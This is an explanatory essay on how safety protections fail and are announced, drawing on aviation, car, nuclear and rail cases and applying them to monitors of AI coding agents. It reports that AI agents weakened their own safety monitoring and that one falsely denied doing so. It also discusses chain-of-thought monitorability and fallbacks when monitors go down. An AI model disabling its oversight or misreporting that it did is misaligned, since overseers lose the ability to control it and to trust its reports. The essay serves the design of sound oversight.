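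*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, recommends that developers measure how readable a model's reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train the model further or deploy it. For instance, a developer could go back to an earlier version if readability fell during training. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but the paper does not bind any company, and it sets no score at which a developer must act. A usable commitment would specify both a score and a response. For example, if the score fell below 0.6, the developer would stop counting the reasoning as a safeguard and require approval for actions that the monitor used to clear.

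OpenAI has delayed its own work for other reasons. The newsletter thezvi quotes an August 2026 report in which chief executive Sam Altman told a journalist that OpenAI was slowing its training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". The company had recently paused training of its Astra model for two weeks, and a larger run was still on hold. Another issue of thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who says the company took a popular internal model out of service for further testing, although this slowed its own work. Neither step was a response to less readable reasoning, but OpenAI could take either one if its models' reasoning became harder to read.

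### When the agent causes the blindness

In October 2026, OpenAI stated in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Such coverage matters because an unmonitored run produces no alarms even when something goes wrong, so it can look the same as a run without problems. The statement leaves open how closely OpenAI monitors weaker models. Outside testers have also found gaps in the company's monitoring.

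The same month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents were only trying too hard to finish their tasks, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

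A fallback should depend more on what caused the outage than on the agent's motive. Ice can disable an aircraft's stall protection by blocking a pitot tube, but an AI agent can disable its monitor through its own actions. A lenient fallback then gives the agent more freedom than it had before. The agent should not be able to change the monitor's settings or the record of which protections are active, and its claim that monitoring is on isn't evidence. If the agent's own action caused the loss of monitoring, work should stop at once, but a server outage can justify a milder response.

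Repeated denials can be a warning sign too. OpenAI watches for attempts by Codex to trick its reviewer, and automatically stops a run after several denials. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

### A graded fallback for a coding agent

The following design is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It applies when the monitor gives no verdict and the agent did not cause the failure.

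1. Reversible actions continue in a separate copy of the project, with no internet access. The software logs each one for later review.
2. Irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or sending an email, wait five minutes in case the monitor recovers. Then a person decides.
3. After 30 minutes without a monitor, the agent finishes its current step and stops.
4. When the monitor returns, it reviews the log before any of the work leaves the copy.

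When the monitor fails, the software needs another way to tell reversible actions from irreversible ones, and fixed limits can do most of this. OpenAI says its own Codex set-up lets the agent write only in certain folders, and that a network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. These limits don't depend on a model's judgement, so they should keep working when the classifier is down. Anything the rules cannot classify, like the deletion of a folder with an unknown name, counts as irreversible.

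To test the design, suppose a company runs 200 agents and the monitor fails for 30 minutes. Each agent would take 60 actions in that time, including one that is irreversible.

| Policy | Unchecked actions | Requests to people | Working time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 12,000, of which 200 irreversible | 0 | None |
| Fail closed | 0 | 0 | 100 agent-hours |
| Ask about everything | 0 | 12,000 | Depends on the reviewers |
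| Graded fallback | 11,800, all reversible | Up to 200 | Up to about 50 agent-hours |

The last figure holds if each agent reaches its irreversible action at a random moment and can do nothing else until the outage ends. Each agent would then lose 15 minutes on average. Agents with other work to do would lose less.

Asking people to approve every request is impractical, because five people who each need a minute per request would take 40 hours to review 12,000 requests. Even the 200 requests under the graded fallback would take them 40 minutes, which is longer than the outage itself. As with Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut, one failure makes every agent ask for help at the same time. Normal staffing won't be enough, because monitors have replaced most human approvals. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with its automatic reviewer than in manual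 mode, and an outage that sent everyone back to manual approval would reverse that reduction within minutes.

A bigger problem is that reviewers approve most dangerous actions. Claude Code users approve 97% of all requests, according to Anthropic. In its trial, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If four of the 200 waiting actions were dangerous, reviewers at these rates would stop fewer than one on average. A working classifier that blocked 89%, as in the trial, would stop three or four.

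Irreversible actions should therefore wait by default until the monitor recovers, and a person should decide only when the delay itself would do harm. Most actions would wait no more than half an hour, a minor delay compared with the harm of a mistake such as deleting the wrong database. People may be more careful with their own work than they were in the trial, and a reviewer who knows that the monitor is down might pay more attention, though nobody seems to have tested this.

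The form of the request may also help. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. People may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but the difference suggests that they read plans more closely. An agent with several actions waiting could present them together and state what each would change and whether the change is reversible. Each approval should still cover one exact action, as it does in Codex, where a user who overrides a refusal allows a single retry.

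Later review also causes a delay. The monitor returns to a backlog of 11,800 actions on top of its normal work. If it can handle an extra 1,000 a minute, clearing them takes about 12 minutes. The agents should stay offline until it has finished, because an agent that read a password during the outage could send it out as soon as the connection returned, and undoing the agent's edits would not prevent that.

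The 30-minute limit keeps the backlog from growing and ends a session that nobody is supervising. But where the agent stops matters, as it does for cars. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. Similarly, a coding agent stopped halfway through moving customer records from one database to another could leave some records in each. The monitor should approve such a job as a whole before it starts, including a way to finish or reverse it without further checks. If the monitor is already down, the agent shouldn't start the job.

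## How should a system announce that a protection is weakened or gone?

People can guard against a danger themselves only if they know that a protection has stopped working. Even a prompt notice may leave out what they need most. On Air France 447, the cockpit display showed that the aircraft had lost protections, but not that the cause was disagreement between its airspeed readings.

An operator needs the answers to five questions:

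- What has failed?
- Which protection is weaker or gone?
- Which protections still work?
- What should the operator do now?
- How certain is any of this?

The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) requires every airliner alert to give the crew enough information to identify the problem and determine the right action. In guidance from the US Department of Transportation (DOT, 2013), a message has three parts: the system (such as HYD for hydraulics), the location (such as L for left) and the condition (such as FAIL). It is meant to lead pilots to the correct checklist. This format keeps messages short, but if the lost protections appear only in the checklist, the crew won't learn about them until someone reads it.

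The table shows one aircraft message and one message from a coding agent, each with a rewrite. The poor aircraft message is close to the one on Air France 447, and all the other wording is invented.

| | Airliner | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Poor message | ALTN LAW: PROT LOST | Safety check unavailable |
| What failed | AIRSPEEDS DISAGREE | No answer from the action monitor since 14:02 |
| What is lost | STALL PROTECTION OFF | No checks on commands or network access, so both are blocked |
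| What remains | STALL WARNING ON, except at very low measured speed | Folder limits still apply; edits inside the project continue |
| What to do | FLY PITCH AND THRUST | Nothing yet. One deletion is waiting; approve it only if delay would do harm |
| How certain | TRUE SPEED UNKNOWN | Cause unknown; next attempt at 14:07 |

Listing the protections that still work is probably the hardest part to get right. A "stall warning on" message would have been false during parts of the Air France stall, when very low measured speeds silenced the warning. Designers have to check whether a protection depends on the failed data before a message can list it as working.

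The message should also distinguish measurements from diagnoses. On Lufthansa 1829, the fault message named sensor 3, the only one that was working. "Sensor 3 disagrees with sensors 1 and 2" would have been true without ruling out that the other two were wrong.

All five answers together are too long to read in an emergency. The cause, the lost protection and the action belong in the alert, and the rest can go on a display that the operator reads next.

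### Alerts and status displays

A system can announce a weakened or lost protection with an alert, which draws attention once, or with a status display, which stays visible for as long as the condition lasts. The cockpit display described in Garmin's *System Alert Messages* combines the two in one list. New warnings and cautions flash until the pilot acknowledges them, with a triple chime for a warning and a single one for a caution.

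According to EASA, some Airbus aircraft sound a "triple click" when the mode changes without a pilot's command. The sound is brief, so a pilot who misses it has to notice the new mode on a display. A change shown only on a status display stays visible, but a busy pilot may not look at it for minutes.

A lost protection usually needs both an alert and a status display. The alert reaches the person who is there when the protection fails, and the status display reaches anyone who comes later, such as a colleague who takes over an agent's session an hour into an outage. Under DOT guidance, the alert for an immediate danger such as a stall should also persist. The sound should repeat, and the crew should be able to cancel it before the danger ends only if it interferes with their response.

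### Warnings, cautions and advisories

The FAA's rule, in force in this form since January 2011, sorts alerts by how quickly the crew must know and act:

| Level | What the crew must do | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Know immediately and act immediately | Red |
| Caution | Know immediately and act later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Know, and perhaps act later | Any except red or green |

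Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example a light and a sound. By this standard, yellow might have been a reasonable colour for Tesla's "FSD Degraded" message, but removing the chime would have broken the rule unless a vibration or other non-visual cue replaced it.

The alert level depends on urgency, so the same failure may need different levels at different times. A crew that loses its stall protection in steady cruise must know at once but has time to respond, which fits a caution. If the aircraft is slow and close to the ground, a warning fits better. EASA is strictest for Category III landings, which pilots make in very poor visibility. Any malfunction that requires them to abandon the landing must produce an alert clear enough to act on "without further interpretation". The same edition of the rules has no specific alerting requirements for Category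 I and II approaches, in which pilots must see the runway earlier.

The FAA also requires a way to silence a malfunctioning alert that interferes with flying. The switch must be hard to press by accident or out of habit, and the cockpit must show unmistakably that the alert is off. Silencing a false stick shaker also removes the stall warning, and a pilot who joins the flight deck later needs to know the warning is off. The same reasoning applies to any monitor.

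### Malfunction lamps in cars

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. A driver may not notice that it isn't working until the car slides, so the US requires a warning lamp. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014) requires the lamp to be in clear view and stay lit for as long as a fault exists. The lamp must generally also light briefly when the driver switches on the ignition, so that the driver can notice a dead bulb. A separate "ESC Off" lamp shows that somebody has switched the function off or put it in a reduced mode.

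The main lamp is still ambiguous. Carmakers may make it flash when stability control is operating, and may also use it for faults in related functions such as traction control, so a driver who sees a steady light can't tell exactly which protection has gone. The light also doesn't have to come on at once. In a letter about the standard, NHTSA explained that the system needs time for diagnosis, and that the official test allows two minutes after the car reaches a set speed. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than three kilometres in that time.

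The newer rule on automatic emergency braking goes further. According to the eCFR, the system must continuously check itself for malfunctions, including reduced performance caused only by a blocked sensor, and light a lamp when it finds one. The lamp must also light if the system reduces its own performance below the required level. Mud on a radar clearly counts, but fog and glare are less certain because nothing covers the sensor and the performance tests exclude both.

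Carmakers don't have to comply yet. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the industry's trade group challenged the rule in court in January 2025 and that the case has been on hold since that February. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, calls this an extension, but the change is still open for public comment. The proposal would also add procedures for verifying that the system can detect a malfunction and alert the driver.

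NHTSA justifies the delay by pointing to early tests in which 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. NHTSA's reasons don't concern the malfunction lamp, so the lamp requirement could in principle keep the earlier date. But the rule bases the threshold for lighting the lamp partly on the braking tests, so an earlier date would need a different threshold.

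### Does it help to show uncertainty?

A warning lamp is either on or off, so it can't show how much reliability remains as a camera gradually becomes less reliable in thickening fog. Researchers have therefore tested displays that show drivers how uncertain an automated car is before it asks them to take over.

In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues put 34 drivers in a simulator for a 20-minute motorway trip at 70 mph. The car drove itself while they searched for targets on a tablet. Fog cut visibility in steps from about 1,000 metres to 91. For one group, an animated heartbeat on the instrument panel showed uncertainty by rising from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the fog thickened. The comparison group had no uncertainty display. In the last scene, the car signalled the driver to take over seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle. At 70 mph, the vehicle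 was then about 220 metres away and still hidden by the fog.

| Measure | With display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first response | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Smallest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.64 m/s² | 2.45 m/s² |

The difference in response time could easily be chance, and it is small compared with the normal variation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, found study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

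Drivers with the display were better prepared when they reacted, though they didn't react much faster. They also correctly answered more questions about the surrounding traffic when the researchers paused the simulation.

Drivers with the heartbeat also reported trusting the car less in thicker fog, while the trust ratings of drivers without the heartbeat didn't change with visibility. Those drivers could see the fog through the windscreen, but apparently didn't connect it with the car's sensors.

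Drivers who had the display solved fewer search tasks even in clear conditions, spent about 12% of the time before the takeover looking at it, and reported more effort. Kunze and colleagues suspect that people would stop making this effort on longer trips, and they cite earlier research in which drivers who watched such a display for a long time missed changes in it.

The study was also small, with one takeover per person, and the heartbeat always matched the fog, which a real car would first have to detect. In an earlier experiment by Helldin and others, summarised by Kunze and colleagues, drivers with a seven-bar uncertainty display looked away from the road for longer and still took over faster. That is a benefit if the display is accurate, but if the car fails to detect that its cameras are blinded, the same drivers could be worse off than with no display.

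*Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, a 2013 simulator study by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, found that showing drivers a simple uncertainty symbol increased the time to collision when the automation failed. Drivers who saw the symbol trusted the system more overall, which is not a safety gain in itself, but they also knew its limits better.

Newer studies support the same conclusion, but with weaker measures. In *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025) showed 60 people simulated drives online, some with an early alert before the request to take over. With the early alert, participants gave better ratings for notice time and preparedness, but found switching from another task only modestly easier. These online ratings can't establish that people would drive more safely.

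*From awareness to intent* (Wang, 2026) studied failures in which the car gives no warning. In a simulator, 48 drivers had a display projected onto their view of the road. Showing what the car had detected improved their awareness of the situation most, which in turn improved their takeovers. Showing what the car planned to do was better for matching their trust to the car's abilities. Displaying what the car has detected could be especially useful for silent faults, because an attentive driver can notice that a pedestrian has no marker even when the car's software has found nothing wrong.

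Extra information can also make performance worse. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) cites a study by Ephrath in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

### The case against more alerts

Every new message competes with existing ones for attention, and false alarms make people less likely to respond to true ones. The F-16's early ground-collision warnings had this effect on pilots. In experiments, people often respond to an alarm at about the rate it has proved true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching.

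Suppose operators respond to an alarm exactly as often as it tends to be true. If an alarm catches 90% of dangers and 80% of its warnings are true, operators respond in 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of dangerous cases. If a more sensitive alarm catches 99% of dangers but only 20% of its warnings are true, they respond in about 20%, so it protects far fewer people even though it misses almost nothing. Real operators also consider how serious the danger is and whether they can check it, so the loss may be smaller.

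Notices about degraded sensing are prone to this problem because fog, dirt and network faults come and go. To prevent a string of alerts in patchy fog, a car could alert the driver only after its sensing range has stayed below 60 metres for three seconds, and clear the message only after 30 seconds above 80 metres. At 105 km/h the car would travel 87 metres during the three-second delay, so it should begin to slow down before the alert. A coding agent has more time, so it could show a quiet status line for the first minute of an outage and raise an alert only if the outage continues.

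Some events need no message. The FAA's 2009 proposal for its alerting rule advised against alerting the crew to conditions they don't need to know about.

Several true alerts at once can also hide the important one. Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse operators, and recommended some automatic analysis of alarms. The 737 MAX pilots faced several warnings caused by one faulty angle-of-attack vane, and the alert that could have pointed to it was inactive on most aircraft.

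Sorting messages by urgency helps, but it doesn't identify the cause. Garmin's display lists warnings first, then cautions, then advisories, and shows at most seven messages. Suppose an air-data fault produces a warning that the autopilot is off, four cautions about lost functions, and three advisories. Those eight messages are too many for the list, and "airspeeds disagree" may be somewhere in the middle. A better list would put the disagreement at the top of its group, with the lost functions underneath.

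Grouping alerts can lead the crew to overlook a second, independent fault if the software wrongly treats it as a consequence of the first. The software should group only effects that the designers have traced to the fault, and list everything else separately. According to DOT guidance, certification may require manufacturers to demonstrate any likely combination of simultaneous alerts, which gives them a chance to find such mistakes. The accidents are good evidence for naming the cause first, but a controlled comparison of grouped and ungrouped alerts would be stronger evidence.

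### Should automation fail obviously?

Bainbridge's more basic objection to smooth automation was that a controller compensating for a growing fault can "camouflage" it until it is beyond control. She argued that machines "should fail obviously" rather than imitate the gradual decline of human performance, because gradual decline makes failures harder to notice.

A controller can mask a growing fault by compensating for it. Suppose one keeps a chemical reactor at 80 °C by opening a cooling valve. As deposits build up in the cooling pipes, the valve opens from 40% to 60% and then to 80%, while the temperature display stays at 80 °C. Once the valve is fully open, the controller can't add more cooling, and the temperature starts to climb. Until then, an operator watching only the temperature would have seen no sign of the fault, though it had been growing for weeks. Something similar happened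 before the XL Airways crash, when the automatic trim moved the stabiliser to its limit as the aircraft slowed.

Bainbridge proposed that the automation monitor unusual movements as well as the final result. In the reactor, an alarm at 70% valve opening would reveal the fault while some cooling was still in reserve. People can't reliably do this monitoring themselves. She cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

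The same masking can occur with AI agents. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's paper to the people who supervise these agents. Suppose an agent's monitor begins to time out, and the software retries each check up to three times. Every action still gets checked, so the user notices only that the agent has become slow. When a check fails four times in a row and the work stops, the outage seems sudden. Showing the user a count of retries would have given them time to prepare.

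An obvious failure has disadvantages too. When the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, the crew noticed immediately, but they had to fly by hand without reliable speeds while they tried to understand why. Bainbridge herself observed that operators who must act quickly can act only on minimal information, and that process operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the plant. Airbus's newer autopilot, which keeps flying with fewer functions as air data disappears, gives pilots some of that time.

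Her argument is strongest against hidden degradation, but a system can reduce its functions gradually and still announce each step. Airbus's design has natural steps, such as the loss of automatic landing. An enforcer that widens its margin continuously has no natural steps, so its designers must choose when it announces a change. A car in fog could always display its current speed limit and the reason for it, and sound an alert only when the limit falls well below the speed of the surrounding traffic.

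The hardest case is the loss of a spare, when performance hasn't changed. An airliner that rejects one of three air-data units may fly as before, but another failure could remove its stall protection. In cruise, an advisory is usually enough. It should show how many units are left and what the next failure would disable, because the crew may want to choose a different airport or avoid icing while all the protections still work.

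## How can operators keep track of which protections are active?

Once an alert has passed, people have to keep track of which protections they still have. This is part of mode awareness, which means knowing what state the automation is in and what it will do next. Pilots often lack it even when the cockpit displays are accurate. Nuclear plants and airlines therefore supplement memory with status panels, lists and deadlines. These help only if the recorded status is correct, and in 2017 the status recorded on a Welsh railway was wrong.

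### What pilots missed

Much of the early evidence comes from *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), a study of how airline pilots use the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, which can fly the aircraft along a programmed route. The system is a controller rather than a safety layer, but like many safety layers it can change state by itself.

In an initial survey sent to 887 pilots, 135 replied with descriptions of times when the system had surprised or confused them. Twenty-eight reports involved mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Only three pilots wrote that after a partial failure they could not tell which subsystems were still active, but partial failures are also rare.

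Twenty pilots then flew a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience on the aircraft and six were finishing their training for it. Sarter and Woods built awkward events into the flight and asked questions during its quiet phases.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 16 of 20 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would have increased the power again |
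| Predict the two main mode messages during take-off | 5 of 20 expected both |
| State when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 recalled the altitude |
| Switch off the approach mode during the final descent | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, and 7 knew none |

During the final descent, the researchers also cut off the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and the beam's pointer vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display. People are slow to notice when something disappears, so a status list should keep the name of a failed protection and mark it "off" rather than remove it.

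Some pilots were also unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one commented afterwards. Sarter and Woods had chosen situations that were likely to cause trouble, so their figures don't show how often pilots lose track on an ordinary flight. But safety layers tend to change state in unusual situations, which is where these pilots had the most difficulty.

### Why automatic changes are hard to follow

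Early automation changed mode only when an operator told it to, so anyone who remembered the last command knew the current mode. An aircraft's flight management system also changes mode on its own when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or to prevent an unsafe speed. For example, if a pilot selects too steep a climb and the aircraft slows down, the system abandons the selected climb rate to maintain a safe speed. The pilot can then no longer tell the current mode from the last command.

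A command's effect can also depend on a state the pilot has not noticed. Sarter and Woods give the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, India, in 1990. In a mode called "open descent", the engines idle and the autopilot ignores altitude limits that the pilots have programmed. Selecting a lower altitude could activate this mode if the aircraft was already within 200 feet of its previous target. The pilot apparently did not realise the aircraft was that close. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to regain power. Similarly, switching off the autopilot on Lufthansa 1829 activated the stall protection.

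According to *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, people can misidentify the current mode, fail to understand what it is doing, or fail to predict what comes next. A label on a display mainly helps with identification. A pilot who reads "alternate law" still has to remember which protections that law lacks.

Operators also have to look at the label. Eye-tracking of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator showed that they checked basic values such as speed and altitude far more than the mode indications. They often failed to verify modes they had selected or to notice automatic mode changes. Looking may not be enough, since Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that a person can look at an indication without understanding it.

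Designers can help operators keep track of protections by showing what each one is doing now, what it will do next and what would make it change. Better training could also help, but Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, argue that poor mode awareness is "not simply a pilot problem". Sarter's later review of twenty years of research, *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, lists poor feedback from the automation among the main causes, along with pilots' incomplete understanding of how it works.

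### Status panels and deadlines in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have to take parts of their protection out of service for testing and repair. Regulatory Guide 1.47, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how the control room should show which parts are out. Bagchi, Gupta and Mandava (1985), in *The Design Of A Bypassed And Inoperable Status Monitoring System*, explain that the indication covers the protection system, the equipment it activates and the systems that support both. The supporting systems matter because an emergency pump cannot run without electricity, even if the pump itself has not been taken out of service.

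The NRC's *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* (1984), a letter to one plant's owner, requires automatic indication of any bypass the plant expects more than once a year. For rarer bypasses, operators can switch on the indicator by hand. This saves wiring, but operators must then remember to indicate the bypasses they are least familiar with.

The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed why such indications matter. Two closed valves blocked the emergency water supply to the steam generators, and the operators took eight minutes to notice. Workers had probably left the valves shut after a test two days earlier. A rule issued after the accident, quoted in NRC guidance, requires automatic indication of the "bypassed and operable status of safety systems". The NRC lists this indication separately from the plant's alarms, so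 a bypass doesn't have to share a list with them.

The NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide* (2010) lists, among the design criteria behind the guide, that testing or maintaining one channel should not normally disable the whole protective function. The panel therefore often shows the loss of a redundant channel. But the guide concerns bypasses and deliberate shutdowns of equipment, so a pressure gauge can drift without lighting its indicator.

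Plants also have deadlines for dealing with failed protections. A typical protection system has four pressure channels and shuts down the reactor when any two detect danger. Under the standard operating limits for Westinghouse reactors, if one channel stops working, the operators have 72 hours to repair it or place it in the "tripped" state, in which it always counts as one of the two detections needed for a shutdown. Otherwise they must shut down the reactor within six more hours. Individual plants can have different limits.

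The table shows the effect, using the earlier invented error rates of 1% for misses and 1% for false alarms in each independent channel.

| Condition | Votes needed from working channels | Missed dangers | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four channels work | 2 of 4 | 0.0004% | 0.06% |
| One channel fails without voting | 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Operators trip the failed channel | 1 of 3 | 0.0001% | 3% |

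After the failure, the plant is about 75 times as likely to miss a danger. Tripping the failed channel reverses this but makes false shutdowns much more likely. The 72-hour deadline gives technicians time to repair the channel before operators have to accept that risk. It also stops people from getting used to a temporary weakness and leaving it in place.

### Flying or running a plant with something broken

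Airliners may depart with some equipment broken, and an airline's minimum equipment list states which items, on what conditions and for how long. In the American system, the common repair limits are 3, 10 and 120 days. A condition might be that the aircraft avoids icing, or that a mechanic puts a label next to the broken switch. The next crew can then learn before take-off which function is missing and plan for it.

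Such a list can miss a connection between two faults. In August 2008, a temperature probe on a Spanair MD-82 in Madrid was heating up on the ground, which it should do only in flight. Mechanics disconnected the heater, which the list allowed because no ice was forecast. The pilots then tried to take off without extending the flaps, and the warning for this mistake did not sound. The crash killed 154 people. Spanish investigators thought one faulty relay could explain both the hot probe and the silent warning, but could not confirm it. Nothing in the list's entry for the heater would have led anyone to test the take-off warning.

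Chemical plants and refineries have similar rules for bypassing a safety function. Under IEC 61511, the main international standard for safety systems in these plants, somebody must authorise and log each bypass, and the operators must have an indication of it. The plant may keep running only if other measures reduce the risk enough. For example, if technicians bypass the switch that stops a tank from overfilling, a worker with the authority to stop the pump might watch a separate level gauge, since watching the one under repair would add no protection.

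### The Cambrian line: seven missing speed limits

On the Cambrian lines in Wales, trains receive their instructions by radio instead of from trackside signals. A control centre sends each train permission to proceed and a maximum speed, which equipment on the train displays and enforces. In October 2017, seven temporary speed limits protected level crossings where people could not see approaching trains early enough. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the report by Britain's rail accident investigators, describes how all seven disappeared:

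1. Shortly after 23:00 on 19 October, the signalling computer restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. The restart erased the temporary limits from its memory.
2. A separate server should have sent the limits again. The part of its software that did this had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database.
3. The same part of the software updated the signallers' screen. The screen therefore kept the green flags from before the restart, which meant that the limits were in force.
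4. Before letting trains run again, signallers had to compare the flags with a printed list. The two matched, and the button for resuming service was available, although the software should have blocked it.

The next morning, the drivers of the first three trains over the line reported no problem. The fourth train passed through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported that the display was wrong. Nobody was hurt. If a person at a crossing could see a train from 100 metres away, a plausible distance chosen for illustration, they would have 12 seconds to get clear at 30 km/h but only 4.5 seconds at 80 km/h.

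The server's own monitors checked its data links to the signalling computer and the signallers' screen twice a second. Both links worked, so no alarm sounded, but nothing checked the software between them. An error message appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked.

The designers knew that the server alone was not reliable enough, so they added the signallers' check. But the check depended on the same software as the upload, so one fault made both fail. RAIB found that either a separate data path to the screen or a monitor on the failed software would have prevented the loss.

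The one clue on the screen was the way the flags reappeared. After a normal restart, they turn red, disappear and return one by one in green. That night they all reappeared at once, already green. Signallers had no instruction to watch for this sequence.

The control centre later began to follow each automatic restart with a second one and to check the speed limits on an independent data logger. Maintenance staff also began to check every day that trains were receiving the limits. According to Stewart (2024), in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, RAIB recommended a technical solution that would not depend on such procedures, and the rail regulator closed that recommendation in March 2024.

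### Commanded, received or working?

A green flag can mean that somebody has switched a protection on, that a computer has received the command, or that the protection works. The table separates these three meanings for the railway and for an AI agent.

| What the evidence supports | Railway speed limit | Monitor of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody commanded it | A signaller entered the limit | An administrator switched the monitor on |
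| The equipment received it | The signalling computer reports the limit | The monitor's server reports that it is running |
| It works from end to end | The limit appears in a train's cab and the train obeys it | The monitor blocks a harmless test action that looks dangerous |

At Three Mile Island, a control room light went out when the system sent a relief valve the signal to close, and operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. It had stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours.

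The Cambrian flags were supposed to show what the signalling computer had received, but after the restart they still showed what it had received before. A time next to each flag could have revealed this, as long as it was the time of the signalling computer's last report and not of the last screen refresh. After a restart, every protection should show "unverified" until new evidence arrives. In March 1993, a technician at the Maine Yankee nuclear plant rebooted a control processor to clear some alarms. The next day, an engineer found that a backup system for shutting down the reactor had not been working since the reboot.

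End-to-end tests can themselves leave a protection disabled. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, the switch that should have stopped a tank from overfilling had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in its working position. The staff didn't know this and had left the padlock off. When the tank's main gauge stuck, the switch didn't stop the filling, and petrol overflowed and exploded.

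A simple formula shows how the two problems combine. If a protection fails silently at a rate of λ per day, a test every T days reveals the failure, and each test has a probability p of leaving the protection disabled until the next one, then the share of time without protection is about

λ × T ÷ 2 + p

Suppose a protection fails once in 1,000 days on average, and one test in 1,000 leaves it disabled. With monthly tests, it is out of action about 1.6% of the time, and with daily tests, about 0.15%. Two-thirds of the downtime under daily testing comes from tests that leave the protection disabled. Testing more often would not reduce that part, but having a second person check the equipment after each test would.

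### When should a protection come back?

A protection that has switched itself off can return in three main ways.

| Rule for return | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically, as soon as the data looks valid | Shortest gap | It keeps switching on and off, or returns on false data |
| Automatically, after a stable period | Fewer false returns | A longer gap, and a frozen sensor looks stable |
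| Only when a person restores it | Time to find the cause | The person forgets, or relies on a false display |

Restoring a function immediately can confuse people who have already begun to work without it. On Air France 447, the flight director, a pair of bars that shows pilots how to steer, disappeared and came back several times. It may have contributed to the pilot keeping the nose up, when the aircraft needed its nose down to recover from the stall.

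A waiting period prevents many false returns, but an intermittent fault can still outlast it if the fault recurs often enough. Suppose a faulty sensor produces normal-looking stretches of random length, averaging 10 seconds. About 5% last longer than 30 seconds, so if the sensor produces 180 such stretches in an hour, a 30-second wait will still let the protection return wrongly about nine times. The wait should therefore grow after each relapse, or the layer should stop using the sensor. Airbus chose the second, stricter option after Qantas 72.

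When nobody knows why a system failed, it is safer to require a person to approve its return to service. But the Cambrian signallers had to give that approval, and their screen showed the wrong information. The person needs evidence from outside the failed system, such as the test train that the railway ran before it resumed normal service that afternoon.

How a protection should return to service also depends on what it can do. A monitor that only warns can usually return automatically with a short notice. A protection that intervenes should wait until an independent measurement matches its sensor's reading, and should check whether it would have to intervene at once. If a limiter that caps a car at 60 km/h returns while the car is travelling at 100, sudden braking could cause a crash, so the limiter should bring the speed down gradually. If an AI agent disabled its own monitor, only a person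 should restore the agent's normal permissions, after a test that the agent could not influence.

### A register for AI agents

A company that runs AI agents could combine these ideas in one register of its protections. The entries in the following example are invented. The time is 14:20, and the action monitor from the earlier examples stopped responding at 14:02.

| Protection | What it senses | Last successful end-to-end test | Present state | Fallback | Who was told | Permission to run without it expires |
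|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action monitor | Commands and the user's messages | 13:50 today, blocked a fake deletion | No verdicts since 14:02 | Reversible work only, in an isolated copy | Engineer on duty, confirmed 14:04 | 14:32 today |
| Reasoning monitor | The agent's written reasoning | 9 days ago, caught a planted plan | Unverified since a model update yesterday | A person approves irreversible actions | Safety lead, confirmed yesterday | 10:00 tomorrow |
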